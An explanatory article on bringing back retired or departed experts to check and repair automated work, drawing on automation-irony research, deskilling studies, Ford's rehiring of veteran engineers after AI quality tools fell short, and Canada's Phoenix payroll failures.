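# Recalling retired and departed experts to check automated work

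## Why an automated organisation may still need its former experts

Recall means bringing back people who used to do a job to check or repair the work a machine now does in their place. They may have retired, lost the job or moved to other work. For example, a payroll office might phone a retired clerk to correct payslips that its new software got wrong.

Cases of recall tend to follow the same pattern. An organisation automates skilled work, and the people who did it leave, some by choice and some not. Errors build up that the remaining staff cannot find or cannot fix, so the organisation asks former experts back. Canada's federal government lost experienced pay advisors as it moved staff pay onto a system called Phoenix, and in 2026 Ford assigned 350 experienced engineers to vehicle quality after disappointing results from automated checks, as Illingworth reported in *The Work AI Handed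 Back* (2026). Real cases often depart from the pattern in some way. For example, only some of the Ford engineers were former employees.

A returning expert adds *audit capacity*, which is the number of people who can find, explain and correct errors in automated output, and the time they have to do so. Three clerks who can each trace a wrong payslip to its cause, and who each have one free day a week to do it, give the payroll office three days of audit capacity a week, while ten such clerks with no free time give it none.

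The *detection rate*, the share of real errors that a checker finds, shows how well checkers use their time. If a supervisor plants 10 wrong payslips in a batch and a clerk spots 8 of them, the clerk's detection rate is 80 percent. The figure can mislead on its own, since a clerk who rejected every payslip would find all 10. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) therefore recommend recording false alarms as well as misses.

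### Noticing, explaining and repairing

*Error Recovery Representations in Interactive System Development* (Jambon, 1997) divides the work of correcting an error into detection, explanation and recovery, and applies this division to system failures as well as to slips by a human operator. If payroll software underpays nurses who change wards in the middle of a month, for example, someone has to notice that a payslip looks low, someone has to work out that the program drops the night allowance on the day of the transfer, and someone then has to correct the rule and pay the arrears.

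Each of these tasks can call on *tacit knowledge*, which is know-how gained by practice that its holder cannot fully write down. In *Tacit Knowing*, the chemist and philosopher Polanyi (1962) gave the standard example of a cyclist who can keep her balance with no idea, or a wrong idea, of how she does it. He argued that recognising things works in much the same way. A medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but Polanyi thought that knowledge useless until the student had learned to apply it at the bedside. A taxonomist likewise needs many years of practice to become expert at classifying new insect specimens.

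Noticing errors probably depends most on this kind of knowledge. If somebody can state exactly what a wrong payslip looks like, a programmer can turn that statement into an automatic check. The errors left for people are largely the ones that break no written rule but look odd to an experienced person. Explaining an error relies partly on manuals and program code, which record some of how a system works, and partly on a sense of which causes are likely, which comes from having traced many faults before.

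Repair varies more in difficulty. Jambon observes that a user can press "undo" without understanding what went wrong, because the command restores the earlier state. Many systems can't be restored this way. After an engine fire, a crew may have to finish the flight with the engine dead, and reaching an acceptable outcome takes skill. Delay can also turn an easy repair into a hard one. In another of Jambon's examples, a pilot who has forgotten the landing gear can at first just lower it, a little later has to abandon the approach and try again, and later still can do nothing. In the payroll office, a clerk who catches the nurses' underpayment before payday can cancel the run. After a year of wrong payments, with tax and pension deductions calculated from them, the office needs someone who knows how those amounts are related.

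Handover notes record only part of what an expert knows. Russian researchers measured how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire, and laboratories in the West managed to repeat the measurement only in 1999, some twenty years later. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, the sociologist Collins (2001) attributes at least some of the delay to a failure to pass on the tacit knowledge of how to make the measurement.

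### Bainbridge's argument

Keeping the experts on staff does not necessarily solve the problem. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made the classic case for this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about process plants and aircraft cockpits. The paper begins with designers who regard the human operator as unreliable and therefore automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

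Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting smoothly with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. Without practice, operators lose their fine sense of timing, among other skills, so one who was once good but has spent years watching a screen may handle the plant like a novice. Something has also usually gone wrong by the time he takes over, so he needs to take unusual actions and use more skill than on an ordinary shift.

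Automation also makes operators worse at diagnosing problems. People retrieve knowledge efficiently when they use it often. Bainbridge argues that knowledge of how a plant behaves develops only through using it and seeing the results, so classroom teaching does little good without practical exercises. Operators also need a picture of the plant's present state, which someone who must suddenly step in doesn't have. Operators of manually controlled plants sometimes came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

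The remaining task, monitoring the automated system, is also hard. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can alert them to problems, but somebody still has to notice when the alarm fails. If a computer takes more factors into account than a person can, and does so faster, the person cannot check each decision. They can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, although the organisation may have installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task.

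In 1983, former manual operators were monitoring automated plants. Bainbridge reported a concern that those plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators could not be expected to have. The most successful automated systems may also need the greatest spending on operator training, because operators have to intervene in them least often. Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short spell of hands-on control in every shift, or practice on simulators where that was impractical.

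The paper bases its argument on scattered studies and does not measure how much skill any workforce lost. It also deals largely with emergencies that unfold in seconds or minutes, and Bainbridge concludes that people free of time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. An auditor of accounts or program code can often take hours over a doubtful item, so not knowing the current state of the system is less of a problem for her than for a pilot, although both lose skills they don't use.

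Gan and Gan, an economist and an AI safety researcher, have since modelled a version of the argument mathematically. Their simulated organisation has an automated checker and decides how much practice to pay for by weighing its cost against the harm from missed errors. With the weakest of three checkers, it keeps all its routine practice and detects 86.8 percent of errors while the checker works and 75.0 percent when the checker first fails. With the strongest, it keeps no practice and detects 99.3 percent while the checker works and 21.5 percent when it first fails. The organisation starts rebuilding its skills at once, and after ten periods the gap during the interruption has narrowed to 6 points. These results depend on chosen parameters, so they show how a better tool can leave a weaker fallback, but not how often it does.

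### Leaving, forgetting and never learning

An organisation can lose the ability to audit its automated work because experts leave, because those who stay stop practising, or because newcomers never learn the skill. Departures are the easiest to see because they appear in personnel records.

An expert who stays may undergo *deskilling*, which means losing a skill through disuse. For example, an accountant who used to calculate the depreciation of machinery by hand may find, after ten years of using software, that she no longer can. (Some writers use the word differently, for a management strategy of giving work to cheaper, less skilled staff.) The loss is called *latent deskilling* when nobody notices it because the automation keeps working. The idea comes from *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), a study of a firm whose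 accountants discovered how much they had forgotten only when the firm dropped the software that did the task for them. By contrast, *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, calls deskilling the most visible of the harms it considers, because scores fall on assessments that the person used to pass. The two accounts are compatible because trainee doctors sit assessments, while an office that never tests its staff without the software has no scores that would reveal the loss.

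A checker can also miss errors without having lost any skill. *Automation complacency* means checking an automated system less carefully because it is usually right, as when a clerk who has seen 500 correct payslips approves the next one unread. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people working with AI agents, warns that a user may keep prompting, reviewing and approving while paying only superficial attention to details that need human judgement. Complacency and deskilling look alike from outside because both lower the detection rate. More practice may restore a lost skill without making a complacent clerk read the payslips.

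*Missed skill formation* is the failure of newcomers to acquire a skill because automation does the work that used to teach it. A trainee who joins the payroll office after the software arrives, and never calculates a payslip, doesn't learn how to in the first place. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a small randomised trial of this effect. In it, 52 programmers were given two tasks using a programming library that was new to them, and half could use an AI assistant capable of writing the full solution. In a later quiz without AI, the assisted group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. According to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, the gap was widest on questions about debugging. The trial defined debugging as identifying and diagnosing errors, which matches the noticing and explaining that an auditor does.

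Scores varied greatly with how people used the assistant. Groups that asked it for explanations, or asked it only conceptual questions, averaged between 65 and 86 percent, while groups that handed over the coding or debugging averaged between 24 and 39 percent. The trial covered a single session, and more than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience. It shows that delegation can stop a competent person from learning one new thing, but it was too short to show what years of delegation do to a beginner.

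Recalling former experts can restore only the skills an organisation lost when they left, and only while they are alive, willing and still competent. A retired clerk has stopped practising, like a colleague who now watches the software, and the system may have changed since she left. The nuclear industry does not assume that skills last without practice. Gan and Gan note that an American reactor operator who works fewer than a quarterly minimum of shifts must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming normal duty. If newcomers never learned a skill, recalled experts can supply it only by teaching them for a while. Once the last practitioners are gone, the whole profession has lost the skill, a possibility that *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) raises for doctors.

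Within those limits, the advantage of recall is speed. Gan and Gan consider a task that requires a capability of 1, where staff lose 10 percent of their capability in each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect. Staff who start at exactly 1 fall to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.729 before the training helps. To stay above the requirement, they have to start at 1/0.9³, or about 1.37. If a share *q* of capability survives each period and help takes *L* periods to arrive, the starting level must be at least the required level divided by *q* to the power *L* − 1. A former expert who could be effective after two periods would cut the necessary starting level to about 1.11. An organisation counting on recall needs to know beforehand whom it would call.

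### When nobody misses the skill

Most automated skills disappear without harm. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, give the examples of handwriting after the computer keyboard and manual gear-changing after the automatic gearbox, and note that maintaining an obsolete skill takes time that people could spend learning a useful one. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* likewise treats changes in what doctors can do as a natural consequence of medical progress. Automation also does not always deskill workers. The 2018 paper on discontinued software cites one study of company-wide business systems that found no deskilling, and another in which workers lost knowledge of the task but made up for it with knowledge of the software. On this view, recall is a temporary expense of automation, because the organisation pays some retirees for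 a year or two, repairs the system, and does not need them again.

Gan and Gan's model lends this view some support. Over a long run of working and failing periods, the organisation with the strongest checker misses 8.8 percent of errors on average, compared with 15.0 percent for the one with the weakest. During interruptions, however, the organisation with the strongest checker does worse, missing 41.3 percent compared with 23.0 percent. The managers in the model foresee the loss of skill and bear the full harm from errors, but still choose to give up the practice. Gan and Gan add that an organisation can need only a small human reserve, or even none, if it has a second independent check or can safely delay the decision or suspend the service until help comes.

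Much therefore depends on whether correcting errors can wait and who is accountable for them. According to the 2023 study, losing a skill becomes a problem when workers remain accountable for a task they no longer understand well enough to step in. Nobody has that kind of accountability for handwriting, but an accountant who can face legal sanctions over a tax report needs to understand its figures, even if software produced them.

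## Ford's veteran engineers and automated quality checks

On 25 June the market research firm JD Power (2026) ranked Ford first among mainstream car brands in its Initial Quality Study, an annual American survey of the problems owners have in their first 90 days with a new car. When the ranking came out, Ford's executives told reporters that the company had relied too heavily on automated quality tools and, over three years, had taken on about 350 experienced engineers, some of them former employees, to help correct the mistake. Ford's statements support only part of the story that many news outlets then told, in which the company sacked its engineers, replaced them with AI and had to take them back.

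The word "recall" has a different meaning in the car industry. In a *safety recall*, a carmaker calls in vehicles it has already sold and repairs a fault for free.

### Who the 350 were

*Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) is one of the fullest accounts of the hiring. The engineers, whom Ford calls "gray beards", came from its former staff and its suppliers, though Rogelberg did not say how many came from each. Ford's description of the group changed within about a week. In its announcement of the survey result, Ford (2026) wrote that it had hired "roughly 300 veteran engineers". A spokesperson then told Rogelberg that the company had hired more than 350. In a further statement, which Rosenholtz included in a 2 July update to *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*, Ford said it had added more than 350 specialists "through internal promotions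 or new talent" and did not mention former employees.

The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026) lists all three routes (rehiring, new hiring and promotion) but gives no figure for any of them. In September, Carscoops' *Ford Cut 7,000 Jobs, Now It's Paying To Get That Experience Back* (2026), citing interviews in the trade paper Automotive News, reported that engineers also came from rival carmakers. Promotions might explain the gap between the 300 hired and the 350 added, but Ford has not confirmed this.

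So the number of former employees Ford brought back is unknown, but it is certainly below 350. Press reports gave different figures. Revell (2026), in *Ford rehires experienced engineers after AI misses the mark*, wrote that Ford had rehired 300 people, whereas Ford said it had hired 300. The Italian car site ClubAlfa reported that all 350 came out of retirement, which none of Ford's statements mention.

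Ford could rebuild its expertise partly because other companies, including suppliers, had kept employing people who had it. An engineer hired from a supplier has been practising until she changes jobs, so her skills have had no time to fade. A company whose competitors and suppliers had all automated the same work could recruit only its own former staff.

### Layoffs and automation

The OECD's public database of AI incidents has an entry on Ford that collects about a dozen headlines from the last week of June, including "Ford Fired Its Best Engineers, Let AI Take Over, Then Brought Them Back". The entry's summary, *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures Lead to Recalls* (OECD, 2026), is labelled as AI-written and also describes Ford as replacing experienced engineers with AI. *Ford hires human engineers after AI layoffs* (Ziegler, 2026) and *Ford Replaced Engineers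 With AI But Had To Hire Them Back* (Bradley, 2026) give the same account.

Kumar Galhotra, Ford's chief operating officer, told journalists that Ford had come to depend increasingly on automation to check quality and had been let down by the results, according to Sellers (2026), in *Ford's 'gray beard' rehire is a warning shot for AI-first workforces*. Charles Poon, the vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, said Ford had mistakenly thought that "just introducing artificial intelligence and ingesting the design requirements" would give it a high-quality product. He also said it had paid too little attention to the knowledge of engineers "that have been with us through many product cycles", which could describe people who never left as well as those who did. Neither man said in these remarks that Ford had dismissed anyone in order to use AI.

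Poon said that many experienced people had left before anyone could pass their knowledge on to the automated systems. The Next Web found him vague about why they left, and pointed to the roughly 5,300 salaried jobs Ford had cut since a peak in 2020. Carscoops traced the loss further back, to a 2019 restructuring that cut 7,000 jobs. Jim Hackett, then the chief executive, presented that restructuring as a way to make Ford more agile and less bureaucratic. Neither report gives the number of quality or design engineers who left.

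The dates also count against the simplest explanation, that Ford replaced its experts with automation. MENA TECH, a technology news site, dates the launch of Ford's two camera inspection systems to January and December 2024. *Ford's Advanced Technologies Aim to Tackle Quality Issues and Boost Efficiency*, an article from September 2024, reports that the first was in use at 20 plants during 2023. Either way, the cameras came too late to replace anyone who left in 2019, and Ford was installing them in roughly the same years as it was hiring veterans. Ford has not given dates for its automated design tools, so they may have played some part in later departures. Jim Farley, the current chief executive, has predicted that AI will replace half of American white-collar workers, which suggests that the company was familiar with the idea of replacing people with software. Most likely, experts left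 for a variety of reasons and Ford then expected software to make up for their absence.

### What the tools checked and what they missed

Ford has described its design tools only in outline. They took in the company's design requirements, the written conditions that a part has to meet, and engineers used them in developing new vehicles. (In one widely read version of Poon's remark the word is "adjusting" the requirements, where other reports have "ingesting". The second makes better sense of what he went on to say about training data.)

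MENA TECH describes the camera systems in more detail. MAIVS (Mobile Artificial Intelligence Vision System) uses smartphones on 3D-printed stands to photograph each vehicle and confirm that it has the right parts. People struggle to do this reliably at the Dearborn truck plant, which builds more than 300,000 F-150 pickups a year in many combinations of trim, wiring and seats. AiTriz, named after its developer, Beatriz García Colado, analyses live video to detect deviations as small as a millimetre. Both systems alert workers while the vehicle is still on the line. In MENA TECH's report, Patrick Fry, an engineering manager at Dearborn, said that many electrical faults used to be found only at final inspection, when repairs could require removing the seats.

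Ford attributes the tools' shortcomings to the information used to train them. Poon called AI a fantastic tool that is "only as good as the information you use to train it", and the people with the best information had left. This explanation is plausible for the design tools, because a program that compares drawings with written requirements cannot catch a fault that the requirements don't cover. For example, a requirement might specify the force a tailgate latch must withstand, but an engineer who has seen road salt seize latches would also ask where the water drains. Polanyi's point about tacit knowledge suggests that some of what the veterans knew would have been missing from the data even if they had spent their last months on the job writing it down.

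The explanation fits the cameras less well. CBT News' *Ford rehires veteran engineers after AI quality push falls short* reported that the cameras missed defects that experienced staff caught, but Ford's statements present them as a success. According to the September 2024 article, MAIVS cut rejections of defective parts at one plant from 63 to zero in nine months. The cameras check whether workers have assembled a car as designed, so a correctly assembled car with a bad design passes and can still fail on the road years later. Ford's trouble may therefore have come less from cameras that did their job badly than from managers who expected them to catch design faults, although Ford hasn't published figures that would settle this.

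Ford has kept adding automation. On an earnings call in autumn 2025 it reported having 900 AI cameras, and by June 2026 it had more than 1,000 across 33 plants. It also runs more than 100,000 automated tests on vehicle software, so it can recheck everything after a late change. In August it published *I'm Ford's VP of Vehicle Hardware Engineering* (Poon, Ghacham, 2026), an interview that covered, among other topics, how AI can detect problems that people can't.

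### What the veterans do

The veterans, whom Ford calls "internal auditors", mainly review designs. They hold mandatory weekly meetings and, before a part's drawings reach a factory, look for ways the part could fail. Because they have no daily production schedule to keep, they have time to check, and they have less reason to pass a doubtful part than an engineer who must also get a new model out on time.

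Mistakes caught at this stage are also easier to fix. An engineer can change a drawing in an afternoon, much as Jambon's pilot can simply lower the forgotten landing gear if he remembers it early. The same change is expensive once the factory has tooled up, and after the cars have been sold it may take a safety recall. Poon described the shift as one from "find and fix" to prevention.

Carscoops gives one example of a defect caught before launch. While testing a new option for the Explorer SUV, a specialist named Samuel Matt and his team discovered that part of the manual tailgate closure did not work. The testing was at an early stage, so the defect never reached a customer. Carscoops does not say whether an automated check had already passed the part.

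The engineers' second task is to improve the tools. According to Carscoops' *Ford Asked AI To Build Better Cars, Then Rehired Humans* (2026), they retrain the AI systems and change how Ford collects data for them. Poon said Ford had recognised that its tools needed training by "the most experienced individuals". The third task is teaching, and some of the returning engineers mentor younger colleagues who had been struggling to maintain quality. This addresses the skills those colleagues had not developed as well as the immediate faults.

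Rosenholtz concluded from this that Ford had brought people back temporarily "to train their own replacements", and Bradley wondered what would become of them once the AI had learned what they know. Ford's recall may turn out to be temporary. If the veterans can turn most of their judgement into training data and teach the rest to juniors, the company will eventually need fewer of them. The need for them in design reviews is harder to end, since each new model brings parts that no earlier data describe. Ford has not said how long it intends to keep the posts. In September, three years into the hiring, Carscoops still counted about 350 specialists at work.

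### Ranking, safety recalls and costs

JD Power's figures confirm the ranking. Owners reported 152 problems per 100 Fords, compared with 156 for second-placed Nissan and 175 for the industry. Ford says it improved by 41 problems per 100 vehicles from 2025, which implies a score of 193 that year, slightly worse than the industry average of 192. Rogelberg says it ranked 10th that year. The fall of 41 is a better measure of the change than the rise to first, which looks dramatic partly because the leading brands are so close together. The industry average fell by 17, so Ford improved by 24 more.

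The survey drew on 78,514 buyers and lessees of 2026 models and on repair records from dealers. It covers only the first 90 days and counts irritations as well as defects. Better cupholders contributed most to the industry's improvement in 2026. JD Power's separate dependability study, which surveys owners after three years, ranked Ford below average in 2025, though among the most improved brands, according to a report carried by ArcaMax. *Vehicle Software Updates Become More Routine, but Fall Short on Perceived Benefit* (2026), the 2026 edition of that study, ranked Buick first among mass-market brands. Owners surveyed for that edition were judging cars from about 2023, when Ford had barely begun hiring its veterans.

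Ford did much worse on safety recalls, breaking the record for the most in a single year in 2025. Rogelberg counts 90 by July, including one that covered nearly 700,000 crossovers and carried an estimated charge of $570 million. MENA TECH later reported 94. A post in *Not a good sign*, a thread on an owners' forum, gives 153 for the full year and says that 42 of them repeated earlier recalls whose repairs had gone wrong. In some of those cases, Ford's software had recorded an update as complete when it was not.

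By late June 2026 Ford had issued 51 more safety recalls, covering over 11 million vehicles. That was more than twice as many recalls as any other carmaker in the United States. On 7 December Kalmowitz (2026), in *Ford's Major Quality Control Issues Were Linked To 2 Recent Deaths*, put the total for the past two years at 249, covering 28,028,949 vehicles. If those are the calendar years 2025 and 2026, and the forum's figure of 153 for 2025 is correct, Ford issued 96 in 2026. That is roughly in line with the 51 in the first half, and would be a drop of more than a third from 2025.

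The number of safety recalls is a poor guide to harm, because each recall counts once whether it covers six vehicles or millions. A filing with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, covers six Explorers whose engine bearings might seize. Ford had identified them from the engine plant's production data. Ford's *New Vehicle Demonstration / Delivery Hold* (2026), a letter to dealers dated 2 April, announces a safety recall of 278 vehicles that had left the factory in the second half of February. OECD's *Ford Recalls Over 4 Million Vehicles* (2026) describes a software defect that could disable trailer lights and brakes on about 4.4 million vehicles from model years 2021 to 2026. The two small recalls look like the result of good checking, because Ford caught the fault within weeks, while vehicles with the software defect had been accumulating for years.

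The financial effect is less clear. Rogelberg reports that safety recalls were costing Ford $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024. In a press release carried in FOX 13's *Ford ranks as the top mainstream brand*, Ford said that its warranty costs fell in 2025 and that it expected them to fall again in 2026, but it gave no amounts. Several reports give a figure of $1 billion for 2026 but differ on what it means. Sellers describes it as a saving, CBT News describes it as the expected bill for warranty and materials, and Rogelberg mentions both. A saving is more plausible, because a bill of about $1 billion would mean that costs had fallen by almost four-fifths since 2024, and Ford would surely have announced that.

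Farley spoke of a benefit to Ford's costs of "hundreds and hundreds of millions of dollars". Rosenholtz attributed this sum to the rehired engineers, and Sellers to the programme of hiring them. In the longer quotation that Rogelberg gives, Farley said that falling warranty and safety recall costs contributed the money, and did not mention the engineers.

### What else changed at Ford

Even if all these figures had improved, they could not show how much the veterans contributed, because Ford changed so much else at the same time. In 2023 it put engineering, manufacturing, supply chain and quality under one manager. It has since replaced about two-thirds of the senior leaders in those areas, brought suppliers into the design process earlier and set up a 40-person software quality team. It now tests vehicles to the equivalent of 15 years or 225,000 miles. Guessing Headlights' *Ford Is Tearing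 Down Engines Every Day* reports that Ford also dismantles finished engines daily, which in one case revealed a badly fitted piston clip after only a few hundred vehicles.

Ford's managers have also given more than one explanation for the recovery. In August, Carscoops' *Ford Fired Two-Thirds Of The Bosses* (2026) relayed an interview in which Farley called the failed launch of the Super Duty truck in 2023 the "catalyst for change". Software faults and a chip shortage had left thousands of nearly finished trucks in car parks. He emphasised managers who had thought the product good enough, and Ford's new willingness to delay a launch until it had fixed the faults. Carscoops' *Jim Farley Says It Took Ford Four Years* (2026) reported that earlier in the summer he had credited four years of work on plants and on what he called the quality operating system. That would mean the effort began about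 a year before the hiring.

Two details of the JD Power result suggest that much of Ford's improvement came from measures other than the veterans' design reviews. The largest improvement was in infotainment, the screens and phone connections. Ford attributes this to better software, which it describes separately from the reviews. The Super Duty also came first in its class in both 2025 and 2026. Ford had settled that truck's basic design before most of the veterans arrived, so much of its recovery must have come from repairs and changes after the launch. The veterans may have helped with those, but their weekly reviews are meant to stop faults earlier. Powertrains also improved significantly, and the reviews and engine teardowns are a more plausible explanation there.

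Time lags affect the safety recalls most. According to MENA TECH, most recalls in 2025 concerned vehicles built before 2023, so later reviews could not have improved them. Galhotra expects the numbers to fall as newer vehicles replace older ones on the road, but told reporters he could not give "a very specific date". Until then, the recall count, whether high or falling, is only weak evidence of whether the veterans are helping.

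JD Power and NHTSA are independent of Ford, but their figures record problems, not why problems became rarer. The explanations come from Ford's own managers, who spoke in the week of an award, and Poon was praising a programme in his own field. His admission of a mistake is some evidence, since companies seldom volunteer one, but he made it while describing a success. Ford could provide better evidence by counting the faults that the weekly reviews find in designs its automated tools have already passed, but it has not published such a count.

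## Canada's Phoenix pay system and its lost pay advisors

On 24 February 2016 Canada's federal government began moving the pay of its 290,000 employees onto Phoenix, a customised version of a commercial payroll program. Phoenix applies fixed rules and does not use AI. By then the government had cut about 1,200 posts for pay advisors, the specialists who entered changes to employees' pay and corrected mistakes. Within five months of the launch, it was asking retired advisors to return.

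Most of what the public knows about Ford's recall comes from Ford, whereas auditors, consultants and members of parliament have all examined Phoenix. Their findings support the view that the government let its experts go too soon. They also describe software that would have caused serious trouble however many advisors the government had kept.

### Cutting the posts

The pay system that Phoenix replaced was 40 years old and at risk of breaking down. A failure in 2003 affected the pay of 4,000 public servants, according to testimony in the House of Commons' *Evidence* (2016). In 2009 the government approved a plan to replace the software and to move the pay work of 46 departments and agencies, which employed about 70 percent of federal staff, to a new Pay Centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. The plan cost C$310 million, and the government expected it to save about C$70 million a year from the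 2016–17 financial year.

Much of that saving depended on employing fewer advisors. Each department used to have its own, about 2,000 in all, according to the Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017). By early 2016 the government had replaced about 1,200 advisor posts in the 46 departments with 460 advisors and 90 support staff in Miramichi. Once Phoenix was running, each Miramichi advisor would have to do the work of 2.6 predecessors. The other 55 departments and agencies kept their roughly 800 advisors.

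The cuts came in stages, with the first 125 or so notices in January 2012 and further rounds in September 2012 and October 2014, according to an official's testimony on openparliament.ca, a website that publishes parliamentary proceedings. In all, about 1,400 advisors learned that the change would affect their jobs. The last round was the largest, with more than 700 notices, according to Goss Gilroy's *Lessons Learned from the Transformation of Pay Administration Initiative*, a review the government commissioned from a consulting firm. Many advisors did not want to move to Miramichi and looked for other work at once, so the shortage began while the old system was still running. Nobody had set up a formal way for them to pass on what they knew.

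### What a pay advisor did

Goss Gilroy heard that some executives brushed off concerns by saying the project was simply "replacing a giant calculator". Every two weeks, Phoenix had to work out everyone's pay under more than 80,000 rules, which came from over 105 collective agreements and other contracts. The advisors' main job was to deal with whatever had changed since the last payday. When somebody joined, left, changed department, took parental leave or stood in for a manager, an advisor had to process the request and enter the details. In testimony on openparliament.ca, the deputy minister in charge of pay said that every such change needed an advisor, and that the government didn't have enough of them.

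Changes that arrived late were especially hard to automate. Suppose an analyst stands in for her manager during March and April, and the form reaches the Pay Centre in June. Someone then has to work out which rate applied on which dates and how much more she should have received. Phoenix worked best when staff entered a change before it happened, but Goss Gilroy found that more than half of transactions concerned dates at least 60 days in the past. Pay for standing in, known as acting pay, accounted for about a quarter of outstanding requests. Phoenix gained a function for late acting pay in March 2017, but 40 percent of acting pay requests still needed some manual work.

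Phoenix also could not automatically apply the complicated shift rules for groups such as nurses, correctional officers and coast guard crews, who make up almost a tenth of federal staff. The easier cases were handled first, and in October 2016 Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Government of Canada update on the Phoenix pay system* (2016) reported that many of the remaining cases needed slow manual calculations and some required research into pay rates from years earlier.

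Goss Gilroy heard that a newcomer could take several years to master this work, and that few people other than the advisors understood how complicated it was. Some of the advisors' expertise was probably tacit, such as a sense of which event in a long pay history was likely to have caused a mistake. But advisors who knew the pay rules did not necessarily know how to use Phoenix. The complete user manual was not ready at the launch, and some transactions had no procedure. Advisors had to guess how to enter them, and many guessed wrong and caused further errors.

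Employees noticed many of the errors themselves, since someone who receives no pay will complain. Explaining and fixing the errors was harder. In a survey by the Auditor General, pay advisors said they often had to re-enter requests that Phoenix had rejected, and often did not know why it had rejected them.

### Requests and errors after the launch

The Auditor General counted the pay requests waiting at the Miramichi centre, and the employees who had made them:

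| Date | Outstanding requests | Employees waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2015 | 41,774 | 15,480 |
| 31 January 2016 (just before launch) | 95,589 | 35,912 |
| 30 April 2016 | 206,223 | 72,182 |
| 30 June 2017 | 494,534 | 152,517 |

An outstanding request may be a change of address rather than an error. Of the requests waiting in June 2017, 11 percent had no financial effect and just over half involved more than $100. The department in charge left some kinds of request out of its figures, so the Auditor General's total was about 29 percent higher. The auditors counted every kind because an advisor has to open a request to find out whether it matters.

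The auditors checked every paycheque for a sample of employees. About 30 percent of employees had at least one error in April 2016, and 51 percent had one in April 2017. Over the year, 62 percent received the wrong pay at least once. By June 2017 the government owed 51,000 employees a total of $228 million, and had overpaid 59,000 others by $295 million.

The 30 percent figure dates from before 21 April 2016, when a second group of departments, with nearly 170,000 employees, joined Phoenix, so some of the rise to 51 percent may reflect their arrival. The audit shows that Phoenix was paying people incorrectly and that the problem got worse over its first year. But it gives no error rate for the old system, so it doesn't show how many of the errors were new.

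### Calling former advisors back

In June 2016 the minister responsible, Judy Foote, ordered the immediate hiring of 100 people for a temporary pay unit in Gatineau, across the river from Ottawa. The government said suitable people were available there (Government of Canada, 2016). It had moved the pay work to Miramichi, and the new unit was near the people who used to do it.

The appeal to retirees followed on 18 July, in a notice from Federal Retirees (2016), an association of former public servants. The government wanted people with at least two years' experience of federal pay work. It offered jobs lasting about three to four months, at an annual salary of $54,374 to $58,586 plus a retention allowance. Recruits had to work in Gatineau or Miramichi and could not work from home, and local candidates had priority. Experience with the software Phoenix ran on was an advantage but not a requirement.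 The notice did not mention pensions, although the United States had waived pension deductions to attract retired programmers before 2000.

Ten days later the deputy minister, Marie Lemay, told MPs that the Gatineau unit had 57 staff and would soon have 115. She thanked the unions for helping to rehire former advisors temporarily. Offices in Winnipeg, Montreal and Shawinigan were about to open. By 19 September the four offices had 220 staff and were due to have 250, according to testimony published by the House of Commons (2016).

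The veterans' department also lent 24 clerks, some of them former pay advisors. According to an official's account on openparliament.ca, an earlier attempt failed because the clerks lacked full access to Phoenix. Transferring them temporarily to the pay department solved that problem.

The government set out to recall its former experts and did bring some back, but no figure is available for how many retirees answered the appeal. Officials and auditors counted the people hired but did not say how many had done the job before. The staff in the temporary offices may have been mostly newcomers, or mostly retirees and former advisors who had moved to other jobs.

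A year later the government was still short of advisors. In August 2017 it offered them a one-time payment of $4,000, double pay for overtime instead of time and a half, and more freedom to carry over unused leave. In its announcement, *New incentives available for compensation advisors supporting Phoenix* (2017), the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat blamed the shortage on the loss of knowledge and expertise when the advisors' jobs were cut. It said that keeping those employees could have provided the necessary staff, "avoiding the current capacity issues". This admission was politically easy for ministers, because the previous government had approved Phoenix and issued the notices, but Goss Gilroy gave it more weight by independently reaching much the same conclusion.

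The extra staff soon nominally outnumbered the 1,200 posts that the government had cut, but they did not restore the lost audit capacity. The pay department had hired or trained 574 people by mid-2017, and other departments estimated that they needed at least 820 more. The total of nearly 1,400 includes people whom departments had yet to hire and others moved from different work. Many also lacked the knowledge of those who had left. In the Auditor General's survey, advisors said they had not received enough training, and the Grand Forks Gazette's *Report says Phoenix pay advisers not being trained adequately* reported that a Senate committee came to the same view in 2018.

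The recruits helped with the oldest cases. In October 2016, 186 advisors worked through a weekend, and the December edition of Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Government of Canada update on the Phoenix pay system* (2016) reported that staff had dealt with the cases of 95 percent of the employees in the original backlog. Meanwhile, new requests piled up. There were only two months between the launch and June 2017 in which the Pay Centre processed more requests than it received.

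### Centralisation, software and late paperwork

The number of outstanding requests more than doubled in the year to January 2016, from 41,774 to 95,589, but Phoenix had not yet been switched on and so cannot have caused that growth. Some of the increase came from departments that were still transferring their files to Miramichi, but Goss Gilroy attributed the backlog at launch to the shortage of advisors. Lemay told MPs that on the day Phoenix went live, the Pay Centre still had 20,000 employee cases that it should have cleared. Departments then sent in overtime claims for another 20,000 employees.

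The launch of Phoenix made the backlog grow much faster. In the year before it, centralisation alone had increased the number of outstanding requests by about 4,500 a month. Over the next 17 months, the number grew by about 23,500 a month. Most of the requests outstanding in 2017 had built up after the launch.

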